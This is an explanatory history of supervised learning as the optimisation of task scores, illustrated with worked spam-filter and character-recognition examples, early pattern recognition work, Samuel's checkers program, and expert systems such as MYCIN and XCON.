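# From programmed to trained AI: supervised learning as the optimisation of task-specific scores

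## Writing rules by hand and training on a score

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence for, such as recognising speech, translating a sentence or playing chess. Engineers have built such machines in two main ways. In a hand-programmed system, people write the rules, formulas or facts that determine how it does its task. For a trained system, people write a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure sets them to make a numerical score as good as possible. Supervised learning is training from examples that pair an input with the desired output, such as a recording with its transcript or a photograph with the name of what it shows.

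For decades most AI systems were programmed by hand. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Mitchell (2026) says that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and found about a decade ago that training them was easier and worked better. In speech recognition and translation, however, trained systems were already ahead in the 2000s.

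### Two ways to build a spam filter

Spam filters illustrate the difference between the two methods well, because around 2000 people were building them both ways. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes trying both. He first spent about six months writing software that looked for particular signs of spam. This was easy at first, as a test for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives (good messages mistaken for spam). But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and the stricter he made the rules, the more good mail they blocked.

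Graham then trained a filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. A program counted how often each word occurred in each group and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. For a new message, the filter combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from neutral into one. Some strong signs of spam were not obvious. For example, "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, was as good a sign as any pornographic term. Graham reports that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail, though he tested it only on his own mail.

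Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) had already made a more careful comparison in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*. They ran two filters over the same 1,099 messages, 481 of them spam. One used the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. The other was a word-counting filter of roughly Graham's type, which they trained on nine tenths of the messages and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The patterns caught 53% of the spam. The best version of the trained filter caught 84%, and 97% of what it blocked was spam, against 95% for the patterns. The trained filter had a slight advantage because it had learned from this one person's mail, while the patterns were the same for every Outlook user, and because the researchers picked the number of words that gave the best result, but the gap is too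 wide for this to explain all of it.

In the trained case, people supplied labelled messages and a learning method instead of rules. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, divides every learning method into a family of possible systems, a score that tells good ones from bad ones, and a way to search the family for the one that scores highest. For a simple word-counting model the search is trivial, because the counts directly give the parameters that make the training messages most probable, but most models have no such shortcut.

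### Ten messages and one threshold

Suppose someone has sorted ten messages by hand, and the filter can use only the number of exclamation marks in each. The five good messages have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the five spam messages have 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

Each message and its verdict form an example. The number of exclamation marks is the input, x, and the verdict is the label, y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail. The filter blocks any message with at least t exclamation marks, so t is its only parameter. A person writing this rule by hand might think, from experience, that good mail never has five or more exclamation marks, and set t = 5. A training procedure tries possible values of t on the examples and keeps the one that performs best.

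| Threshold t | Good mail blocked | Spam let through | Errors | Cost if a blocked good message counts 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The hand-set threshold makes three errors, and the best threshold, t = 2, makes one. Every threshold makes at least one error, because one good message and one spam message both have three exclamation marks. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives a similar example, in which the sex of a sea snail is predicted from the number of rings on its shell. Even the best rule of this kind, "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine, is often wrong.

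In the last column of the table, where losing a good message counts as nine times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the best threshold changes to 4. Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose a weight of nine for a filter that returns a blocked message and asks the sender to resend it, and 999 for a filter that deletes blocked mail. On their real messages, the trained filter beat the keyword patterns at each of these weights, but at 999 both did worse than no filter.

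A loss is a number that says how bad one output is, given the desired one. In the errors column the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the examples in hand is the empirical risk. For a filter f and n examples it is

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

which comes to 0.3 for t = 5 and 0.1 for t = 2. Some fields prefer to speak of the value or reward of an output and to make it as large as possible. This is the same operation with the sign changed. If value = −loss, the two filters have average values of −0.3 and −0.1, and the filter with the largest value is the one with the smallest loss. Hardt and Recht simply allow a loss to be negative and read it as a reward.

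The owner of the mailbox already knows which of the ten messages are spam. The mail that matters is the mail still to come, and the quantity that describes it is the expected risk:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y are a message and its label drawn at random from the same source as the examples, and E is the average over all such draws. Nobody can compute this average, because nobody has all the messages. Domingos points out that learning is unusual among optimisation problems because people don't have access to the function they want to optimise and have to use the error on the examples in its place.

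The score on the training examples can be a poor stand-in for the score on new ones. A program that memorised the ten messages would make no errors on them but would have no basis for handling an eleventh. Domingos gives the example of a system that is right on 100% of its training examples but 50% of new ones, when another in the same family would have been right on 75% of both. People therefore divide their examples into a training set, used to set the parameters, and a test set, used only to judge the result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three conditions that make the test score a fair estimate of the expected risk: the test examples had no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. (It is harder to establish what can be guaranteed about unseen cases from the training set alone, and a mathematical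 theory of this dates from the 1980s.) When many groups compare their systems on the same task, data and score, and rank them publicly, they have a benchmark.

### One step of gradient descent

With one parameter and ten messages, trying every threshold is easy. With thousands of parameters it is hopeless. Gradient descent uses slopes instead. For each parameter, the procedure works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and by how much, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it:

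new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

The error count has no useful slope because it changes only when the threshold passes a message. Moving the threshold from 4.5 to 4.6, for example, still leaves three errors. Hardt and Recht note that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for simple weighted sums, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. People therefore usually replace the score they care about with a surrogate loss, which is easy to optimise.

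For the ten messages, let the filter give a number between 0 and 1 in place of a verdict,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b))

where w and b are the parameters, and let it block a message if p is above 0.5. A common surrogate is the logistic loss, which is −log p for a spam message and −log(1 − p) for a good one, with natural logarithms. It is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong end.

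Training starts with w = 0 and b = 0. Every message gets p = 0.5, the average loss is 0.693, and the filter blocks nothing, so it makes five errors. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y)x. The good messages contribute 0.5 × (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 2.5 and the spam messages −0.5 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 8) = −11.5, so the average over ten messages is −0.9. The slope with respect to b is the average of p − y, which is zero because there are five messages of each kind. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 0.09 and b stays at 0. The average loss drops to 0.626, and the filter now blocks every message with at least one exclamation mark and makes three errors.

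Further steps bring w to about 1.57 and b to about −3.72, where the slopes are zero and the average loss is at its minimum, roughly 0.30. With these values, p passes 0.5 between two and three exclamation marks. This filter makes two errors, while one in the table above makes only one. The procedure still worked correctly. The logistic loss is large for a good message far on the spam side of the cutoff, so the good message with three exclamation marks has raised the cutoff towards three.

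Working filters used the same arithmetic. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, combines hand-written rules with trained weights. It adds up the weights of the rules that a message triggers and compares the total with a threshold. According to the Apache SpamAssassin project, a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate solutions) set the weights until version 3.0.0, when a program by Henry Stern replaced it. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) reports that the old search took several hours on a fast machine and the new program takes about 15 seconds. Stern's program uses stochastic gradient descent, a variant that takes the messages one at a time in shuffled order. For each rule that a message triggers, it changes the weight in proportion to p(1 − p)(y − p). The extra factor p(1 − p) arises because the program's default loss is the squared difference between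 p and the label.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

People want a spam filter to keep junk out of their mailbox without losing any real mail. That goal is not itself a number, so they judge the filter by a task-specific score, or metric, such as its error rate or the cost in the last column of the table. Training minimises or maximises an objective function, usually the average loss plus a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. In the example, the finished filter computes whether 1.57x − 3.72 is greater than zero. The loss was used in training, but the filter does not calculate it when a message arrives.

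The training loss, the evaluation metric and the true goal can all differ. The keyword patterns in Outlook had an accuracy of 98% when each lost legitimate email counted 999 times, yet their users would have been better off without them. The filter with the lowest logistic loss did not make the fewest errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka remark that the metric need not be the loss used in training, and that a system may even be tested on a task it was not trained for. Domingos concludes that because the objective is only a proxy for the true goal, optimising it fully may be unnecessary, and a less than perfect optimum is sometimes better.

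The last gap, between the objective and what the system computes, is the least obvious. Androutsopoulos and colleagues observe that a message is spam because somebody sent it blindly to thousands of people, whatever it says. Their filter uses only the words in a message. This worked because spam at the time had its own vocabulary, but a polite, plainly worded mass mailing would still be spam. The training labels depended on how a message was sent, while the parameters record the vocabulary that happened to go with it.

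### What people still decide

Training sets the parameters automatically, but people still have to define the task and provide the data. Graham wanted each user to have two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that users could decide for themselves what counts as spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the project's instructions for setting new points, calls for about a million messages that about fifteen volunteers have sorted by hand. By default, Stern's program also adds extra copies of good messages to the training set to make the filter less likely to block them. People can therefore express a preference about errors through the data as well as through the loss.

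People also choose the family of models, which limits what training can find. A filter that looks at single words has one probability for "offers", whether the message says "special offers" or "this approach offers". Graham expected that looking at pairs of words would distinguish the two. People also choose the score, including how heavily it penalises losing a legitimate message. At SpamAssassin, they had the final say on the parameters as well, since the developers put the new points to a vote before releasing them.

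The labels make this learning supervised. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a history of research funded by the US defence research agency, compares supervised learning to having a teacher who shows the correct output for each input. Reinforcement learning is more like having a critic, who rewards or penalises what the system did without showing what it should have done. In unsupervised learning, the system has neither a teacher nor a critic and learns only from the structure of the data, for instance by grouping similar items.

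## 1955 to 1973: character readers, game players and the loss function

Researchers began setting machines' parameters from labelled examples in the 1950s. Most called their subject pattern recognition, and their most common problem was reading printed or handwritten characters. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020), a history of this work, argues that the field already contained much of today's machine learning by the early 1960s. Minsky's early survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, listed pattern recognition and learning among AI's five main areas, along with search, planning and induction.

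### Telling A from O

In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory presented a plan for a machine that would tell a capital A from a capital O. They wanted to study how a reading machine might work rather than build an efficient one. Dinneen (1955) explains in *Programming Pattern Recognition* that they chose letters because straight lines were too simple and faces too complicated.

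Their computer stored each letter as a grid of 90 by 90 cells, each black or white, and applied simple operations to the grid. An averaging operation counted the black cells in the 5 by 5 square around each cell and made the cell black if the count reached a threshold. A threshold of 5 removed specks and filled holes, while a higher one thinned the letter. An edging operation kept only cells where the surrounding image was lopsided. Depending on its threshold, this left the outline of the letter or just its corners, junctions and stroke ends. Averaging took about 20 seconds a letter and edging took two minutes. The final step would be to count the blobs that remained. Some As were reduced to five blobs, presumably the apex, the two junctions of the crossbar and the two feet.

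This procedure never compares a letter with a perfect A. Dinneen defined a pattern as the set of all images that lead to the same output. People recognise As of many sizes, angles and typefaces, and Selfridge thought these had no single thing in common that made them As. A designer who started from an ideal letter would have had to foresee every way a real one could differ from it. Selfridge instead proposed to find useful sequences of operations by trial and error on labelled images. Mendon-Plasek reports that Selfridge justified this by a view of human perception: "experience alone affects the kind of thing we regard as significant."

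In 1955 the learning was still mostly a plan. The two men had picked the operations and thresholds themselves, and they had not yet programmed the blob counter. Their next step was to try a sequence on many examples of the letter A and plot how the number of blobs varied.

Some years later, Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern-Recognition Program That Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts Its Own Operators*, divided existing programs into those that people had elaborately prepared for particular patterns and those that started blank and adjusted their own values. They complained that the first kind often failed on characters that looked only trivially different to the eye.

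### Two rules for correcting weights

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the best-known machine that adjusted its own values, the perceptron, in 1957. Hardt and Recht describe a device with 400 light sensors that sorted images of 20 by 20 points into two classes. It multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and chose one class if s was positive and the other if it was not. With the desired answer y written as +1 or −1, the perceptron's learning rule is:

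- if s has the same sign as y, change nothing;
- otherwise, add y times each input to its weight, and add y to b.

Rosenblatt did not derive this rule from a loss, but Hardt and Recht point out that it is stochastic gradient descent, the one-example-at-a-time method that Stern used for SpamAssassin, on a suitable objective. One such objective is the average of the loss max(0, −ys), which is zero when the answer is right and otherwise equals the distance of s from zero. When the answer is wrong, the slope of this loss with respect to each weight is −y times that weight's input, so a step of size 1 gives exactly the perceptron's correction.

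Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, used a different correction, now known as the least-mean-squares rule. It applies to every example, right or wrong:

new weight = old weight + a × (y − s) × input

where a is a small step size, and b changes in the same way with an input of 1. This is gradient descent on the average of (y − s)², the mean squared error. (The slope of the square contains a factor of 2, which the step size absorbs.)

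The exclamation-mark filter from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose that w = 1, b = −1 and a = 0.01, and that the filter should output +1 for spam and −1 for good mail.

| Message | s | Desired | After the perceptron rule | After least mean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 3 exclamation marks | 2 | −1 | w = −2, b = −2 | w = 0.91, b = −1.03 |
| Spam, 8 exclamation marks | 7 | +1 | no change | w = 0.52, b = −1.06 |

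The filter already classifies the second message correctly, but the least-mean-squares rule still changes the weights because 7 is far from the desired value of 1. Repeated small steps on all ten messages bring s close to 0.29x − 0.82, which is positive for three or more exclamation marks. The resulting filter makes two errors, as did the one trained on the logistic loss. The perceptron rule never stops changing the weights on these messages, because no threshold classifies all ten correctly and every mistake triggers another correction.

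If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes, however many examples it sees. In the proof, b is the weight of an extra input that is always 1, and all weights start at zero. Suppose that some set of weights u, of length 1, gives every example a score on the correct side of zero by at least g, and that no input is longer than R. Each correction raises u·w by at least g. It also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the score w gave that example was not on the correct side of zero. After M mistakes, u·w is therefore at least Mg, and the length of w is at most R√M. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w. So Mg ≤ R√M, and M is at most R²/g².

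Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press in 1958. The *New York Times* then reported that the Navy expected a computer able to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt himself was interested in the brain, and subtitled *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) "Perceptrons and the Theory of Brain Mechanisms". Researchers in the 1960s also tried networks with several layers of weights, but good ways to train them spread only later.

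### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM used training to improve a program that played checkers, and described the work in papers of 1959 and 1967. The program searched a few moves ahead, assuming that each side would choose its best move. It could rarely search to the end of the game, so it needed a way to evaluate the positions where the search stopped. Samuel used a weighted sum of terms such as the difference in pieces, the freedom to move and control of the centre. He wrote 38 terms by hand, and the program used 16 of them at a time.

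In one method of training, Samuel's program played against a copy of itself. It scored the current position directly, then scored it again by looking ahead, and treated the second score as more accurate. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the terms that had counted in favour of the position needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and used these correlations to set the weights. It replaced terms whose correlations stayed low with others from the reserve.

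This method can fail because a formula that gives every position the same score would agree perfectly with its own look-ahead but be useless for playing. Samuel guarded against this by keeping the weight of the piece difference fixed and large. He reported in 1959 that, with this weight fixed, a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

Samuel also trained the program on recorded games between masters, which is closer to supervised learning because the master's move serves as the desired output. For each recorded position and each term, the program counted how many of the other legal moves the term rated lower than the master's move (L) and how many it rated higher (H). After adding up these counts over many positions, it calculated

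C = (L − H) / (L + H)

and used C to set the term's weight. If there are seven other legal moves, and freedom to move rates five of them below the master's choice and two above it, that position alone gives C = 3/7, or 0.43. A term that always put the master's move first would get 1, and an irrelevant one would get about 0. As in Graham's spam filter, counting gives the parameters directly, without a search.

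The score here measures agreement with masters, not winning. A strong move that the master did not choose counts against the terms that favour it. A weighted sum is also poor at representing terms that matter only in combination, and by 1967 Samuel preferred tables that gave a learned value to each combination of several terms. The program was much stronger by then, but still could not outplay checkers masters.

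### What it costs to misread a four

The perceptron rule treats every wrong answer as the same kind of mistake, but in a business some mistakes cost far more than others. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, gave the example of a machine reading a four. If it registers an asterisk, somebody will probably notice, but if it registers a nine, the wrong amount may go into the accounts.

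Chow took the mathematics for this from Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. Wald treated a statistical decision as a game between an experimenter and Nature. Nature picks the true state of affairs, and the experimenter picks a rule that turns observations into decisions. Each combination of true state and decision has a loss. Wald published the first version of this theory in 1939 and the full version in *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950.

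Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied the theory to reading machines. The designer assigns a loss to every possible decision for every possible true character. Given an image, the machine works out how probable each character is, and chooses the decision d with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of d = sum over characters c of P(c given the image) × loss(d, c)

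Suppose a smudged image is a 4 with probability 0.50, a 9 with probability 0.45 and an asterisk with probability 0.05. Reading a digit as an asterisk has a loss of 1, every other error has a loss of 10, and a correct reading has a loss of 0.

| Decision | Expected loss if every error counts 1 | Expected loss with unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Asterisk | 0.95 | 0.95 |

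If all errors count the same, the best decision is the most probable character, 4. With the unequal losses, the best decision is the asterisk, although it is the least probable of the three. On a clearer image, where the 4 has a probability of 0.97 and the asterisk 0.01, the expected loss is 0.3 for reading a 4 and 0.99 for reading an asterisk, so the machine should read a 4.

Chow wrote that the loss "should be regarded as negative utility" and could stand for an amount in dollars. He also offered a version for designers who didn't want to assign losses to errors, in which they fixed the share of characters the machine could refuse to read and minimised the error rate under that condition.

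Chow's method uses the loss to make the decision on each character rather than to train the parameters, which need not come from examples. But the method requires the probabilities, which were hard to obtain for a real machine. In *Learning to recognize patterns in a random environment*, Abramson and Braverman (1962) treated learning as estimating these probabilities from earlier observations, with the aim of minimising the probability of error.

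Such learning combines a designer's guess with labelled examples, weighting each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose the designer guesses that the letter A covers 30 cells on average, and the guess has a variance of 25. Individual As vary around their true average with a variance of 100. If four labelled As cover 40 cells on average, that average also has a variance of 25, so the estimate is 35, halfway between the guess and the data. With a hundred As averaging 40 cells, the estimate would be 39.6, and the guess would hardly matter.

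Mendon-Plasek writes that Abramson and Braverman had every element of supervised learning except the word "supervised". That word was in use by 1964, when researchers contrasted the supervised problem with a "nonsupervised" one. People also spoke of learning with and without a teacher. By 1973 a standard textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart had chapters on both supervised and unsupervised learning. In 1971 the Soviet scientist Alexander Lerner remarked that learning was no longer a mysterious property of living beings, since it had become the minimisation of a loss function.

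### Fifty writers on punched cards

The theory needed data, which was scarce. At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman had to build a machine to read the tickets on which telephone operators wrote down long-distance calls. Highleyman (2017), in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis*, recalls that he collected hand-printed digits from fifty people and scanned them on a 12 by 12 grid, because a punched card has twelve rows. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, he looked for a weighted sum that separated the two, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the number of misread digits. He used half of the samples for this and tested on the other half, getting 73% correct, and Bell Labs ended the project.

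His data stayed in use longer. The full set contained 1,800 characters, one copy of each capital letter and digit from each of 50 writers, and Highleyman offered to post copies of the cards to anyone who paid for duplication and shipping. Hardt and Recht consider it the first machine learning benchmark, although they estimate that fewer than twenty copies existed. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs trained on the characters from 40 writers and tested on those from the other 10, and Chow then used the same split. John Munson, Duda and Hart at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) later ran more extensive experiments on the data.

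| Method on Highleyman's letters and digits | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method, based on small groups of image points | about 60% |
| SRI, copying the label of the most similar training image | 47.5% |
| Chow's statistical recogniser | 41.7% |
| SRI, perceptron training on 84 edge detectors | 31.7% |
| People reading the same images | 15.7% |

Guessing would give an error rate of about 97%, so all of these systems had learned something. But the images were so coarse that people also misread many of them, and there were only fifty examples of each character. Bledsoe suggested that good performance might take a thousand alphabets, and there is some evidence that he was right about needing more data. The blog post *A 96% Accurate OCR System from 1959* revives the method of comparing images by random pairs of points, and reports about 96.4% correct on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten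 digits from 1998. MNIST is an easier task, with ten kinds of character instead of 36 and sharper images, so more data explains only part of the improvement.

Machines now recognise single digits almost perfectly. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) shows that a classifier that does well on isolated digits may still do poorly on numbers of several digits written by one person.

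Munson wanted to read Fortran programs handwritten on coding sheets. In an early experiment, his group trained on three alphabets from each of 12 writers and correctly read 80% of the characters from four new writers. *Experiments in the Recognition of Hand-Printed Text* (Munson, 1968) describes in detail a larger, later experiment with 46 kinds of character, 4,416 training samples from 32 people and 2,346 test samples from 17 others. The program had separate weights for each kind of character and chose the one with the highest weighted sum. After a mistake, it added the input to the weights of the correct character and subtracted it from those of the wrong one, which extends Rosenblatt's rule to many classes.

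The best system got 85% right on the new writers, and people got about 95.5%. When Munson trained and tested it on his own handwriting alone, it got 97%. The remaining errors would still have ruined most programs, so the group planned to use the grammar of Fortran to correct them.

Munson's group had designed many of the features by hand, including 68 measures of loops, hollows and stroke ends. They first tried such features in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and the results were very poor. Asking whether a character had a closed loop, for example, was useless because noise created false loops and filled in real ones. Munson concluded that when writing varies this much, a system has to consider all the features together. A weighted sum does this, so one misleading feature need not decide the outcome. He still regarded the choice of features as the greatest problem in pattern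 recognition, and training did not solve it.

### Why offices bought fixed templates

Published results gave buyers little help in choosing a method. Munson complained that recognition rates were often meaningless because researchers did not describe the task well enough. The same system could score 85% or 97% depending on whose writing it read. Highleyman's cards were a rare shared test set, and such sets were not widely used until the 1980s. Decision theory offered a common standard, but builders whose machines already read 99% of the characters they were given saw little need for it. Mendon-Plasek finds that many engineers ignored it until the early 1970s.

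Businesses could also get accurate readings more cheaply by changing the print. *What Was Promised, What We Have and What Is Being Promised in Character Recognition* (Holt, 1968) describes commercial machines that compared each character with stored templates, and typefaces designed to suit them. Makers typically guaranteed fewer than one wrong character in 50,000. Machines that had to read about five ordinary typefaces got roughly one character in 2,500 wrong, and those that had to read any typeface got about one in 500 wrong. For handwriting, the machines on sale relied on writers who had practised forming their characters carefully.

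Training was possible for such typefaces too. Griffin, King and Tunis, in *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, used a variant of Rosenblatt's method to set the weights of a reader for the magnetic characters on bank cheques. But Holt saw little commercial case for a machine that could learn, because it would need to learn only once or occasionally, and the extra equipment would otherwise sit unused. Jacob Rabinow, who built reading machines, said in 1968 that no customer had ever asked him for one that programmed itself.

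Holt's objection depends on each reader needing its own hardware for learning. But Munson had already simulated his learning machine on a general-purpose computer, though some runs took days. There was also still demand for machines that could read ordinary handwriting. In January 1973, Sammon, McGrath and colleagues (1973) reported to the US Air Force on an effort to design a machine that would read unconstrained hand-printed characters as well as people do. They had begun by collecting a large set of samples and correcting its labels.

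## 1965 to 1990: expert systems and the cost of entering knowledge by hand

While engineers were adjusting weights so that their systems could read characters, most of the leading American AI laboratories programmed their systems by hand. They practised symbolic AI, which treats thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. A symbol can stand for anything, such as a chess piece or a disease. A program combines symbols into statements and derives new statements from them.

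In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote an early example, the Logic Theorist. According to Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a famous mathematics textbook. In a 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If so, a machine with suitable symbols and rules would be intelligent, and anything intelligent, including a person, would be a symbol system. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, this idea was central to AI by the mid-1970s.

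Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University thought a program's knowledge mattered much more than its method of reasoning. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he wrote that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He pointed out that people, the best general problem-solvers known, do poorly outside their specialities, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. From 1965 his group built DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of organic molecules. Programs of this kind became known as expert systems. They have a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of one field, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case.

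### Rule 37

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recalls that the team chose rules partly because the doctors who supplied the knowledge could follow and criticise them. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, and there were almost 500 by 1978. Rule 37 has four conditions:

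- nobody knows the identity of the organism with certainty;
- its Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups, is negative;
- it is shaped like a rod;
- it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in air.

If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain). An expert chose it by judgement rather than by fitting it to patient records.

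The conditions can be uncertain too. In Shortliffe's example, the negative stain has a certainty of 1.0, the rod shape 0.8 and the aerobic growth 0.6. The program takes the lowest of these, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. (It ignores the rule if any condition is at 0.2 or below.) When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties x and y, the program combines them as

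x + y × (1 − x)

so a second rule worth 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, a method known as backward chaining. To choose a drug, it needed the organism's identity. Rule 3 could identify the organism from its family, and rule 37 could determine the family. When no rule could establish a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

The doctor could also question the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints rule 37, listing the conditions already established and the one still open. The doctor types WHY again, and the program prints rule 3. When the doctor asks how the program established the Gram stain, it replies that the doctor provided it in answer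 to question 11.

By the time of this consultation, the team had changed rule 37. It now covered bacteria that can grow with or without oxygen, and applied only to infections caught outside hospital. The team could make such a correction by editing one statement, and the program used the new version in its next consultation.

These explanations accurately listed the rules that had produced the advice, but MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules condense models of disease that the program does not contain, which also makes the rules harder to modify. The team had expected the knowledge base to be good enough for teaching medical students, but found that it was not. William Clancey, who worked on the teaching program, had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided that having a representation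 is not the same as being intelligent.

### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN's advice was nevertheless very good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis chosen by a physician unfamiliar with the program. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put all the prescriptions into the same format and a random order. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them without knowing that a computer had taken part. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

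| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best of the five specialists | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, so the study shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. The low percentages partly reflect disagreement among the evaluators. In one case MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. By a more objective measure, MYCIN's treatment would have worked against the actual organism in all ten cases, while two of the five specialists each chose a treatment that would have failed in one case.

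The system reached this level without a training set of meningitis cases. For one patient, the best treatment was a drug combination that had appeared only in recent journals, and the team had typed it in. A system that learned from past cases could not have recommended the combination until doctors had used it on enough patients. Rules could also cover diseases too rare to provide many examples.

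Yet the team never tried MYCIN on hospital wards and retired its knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the project's book, explains that a consultation required typed answers to 50 or 60 questions, and doctors preferred to phone a colleague. Other computers in the same building could have supplied some of the answers.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX machines, so almost every order was different, and a typical one had about 90 components. Somebody had to check that nothing was missing and work out how everything fitted together. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* says that DEC failed to write a conventional program for this and then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program,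 first called R1 and later XCON, had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. It configured 95% to 98% of them correctly, and the estimated savings were $25 million a year.

XCON also needed constant work. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. Many changes reflected DEC's new products, and a trained system would have needed updating for those too. XCON still performed well, but its rules were becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

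### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

A small expert system could be built with little labour. Feigenbaum's group built PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, by removing the medical rules from MYCIN and adding 55 new ones. This took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined agreement. But as systems grew, entering knowledge became the main limit on progress, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

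Entering knowledge by hand took a lot of work partly because experts cannot state everything they know. Feigenbaum observed that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that much of this knowledge comes out only when somebody takes the expert through many specific problems. PUFF's expert was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from his own rules. The MYCIN team found that first versions of rules were often too general, and that experts criticised a rule far more easily when they saw it applied to a case. Every correction therefore required a suitable case, the expert's time and usually an engineer to turn the expert's answer into a rule.

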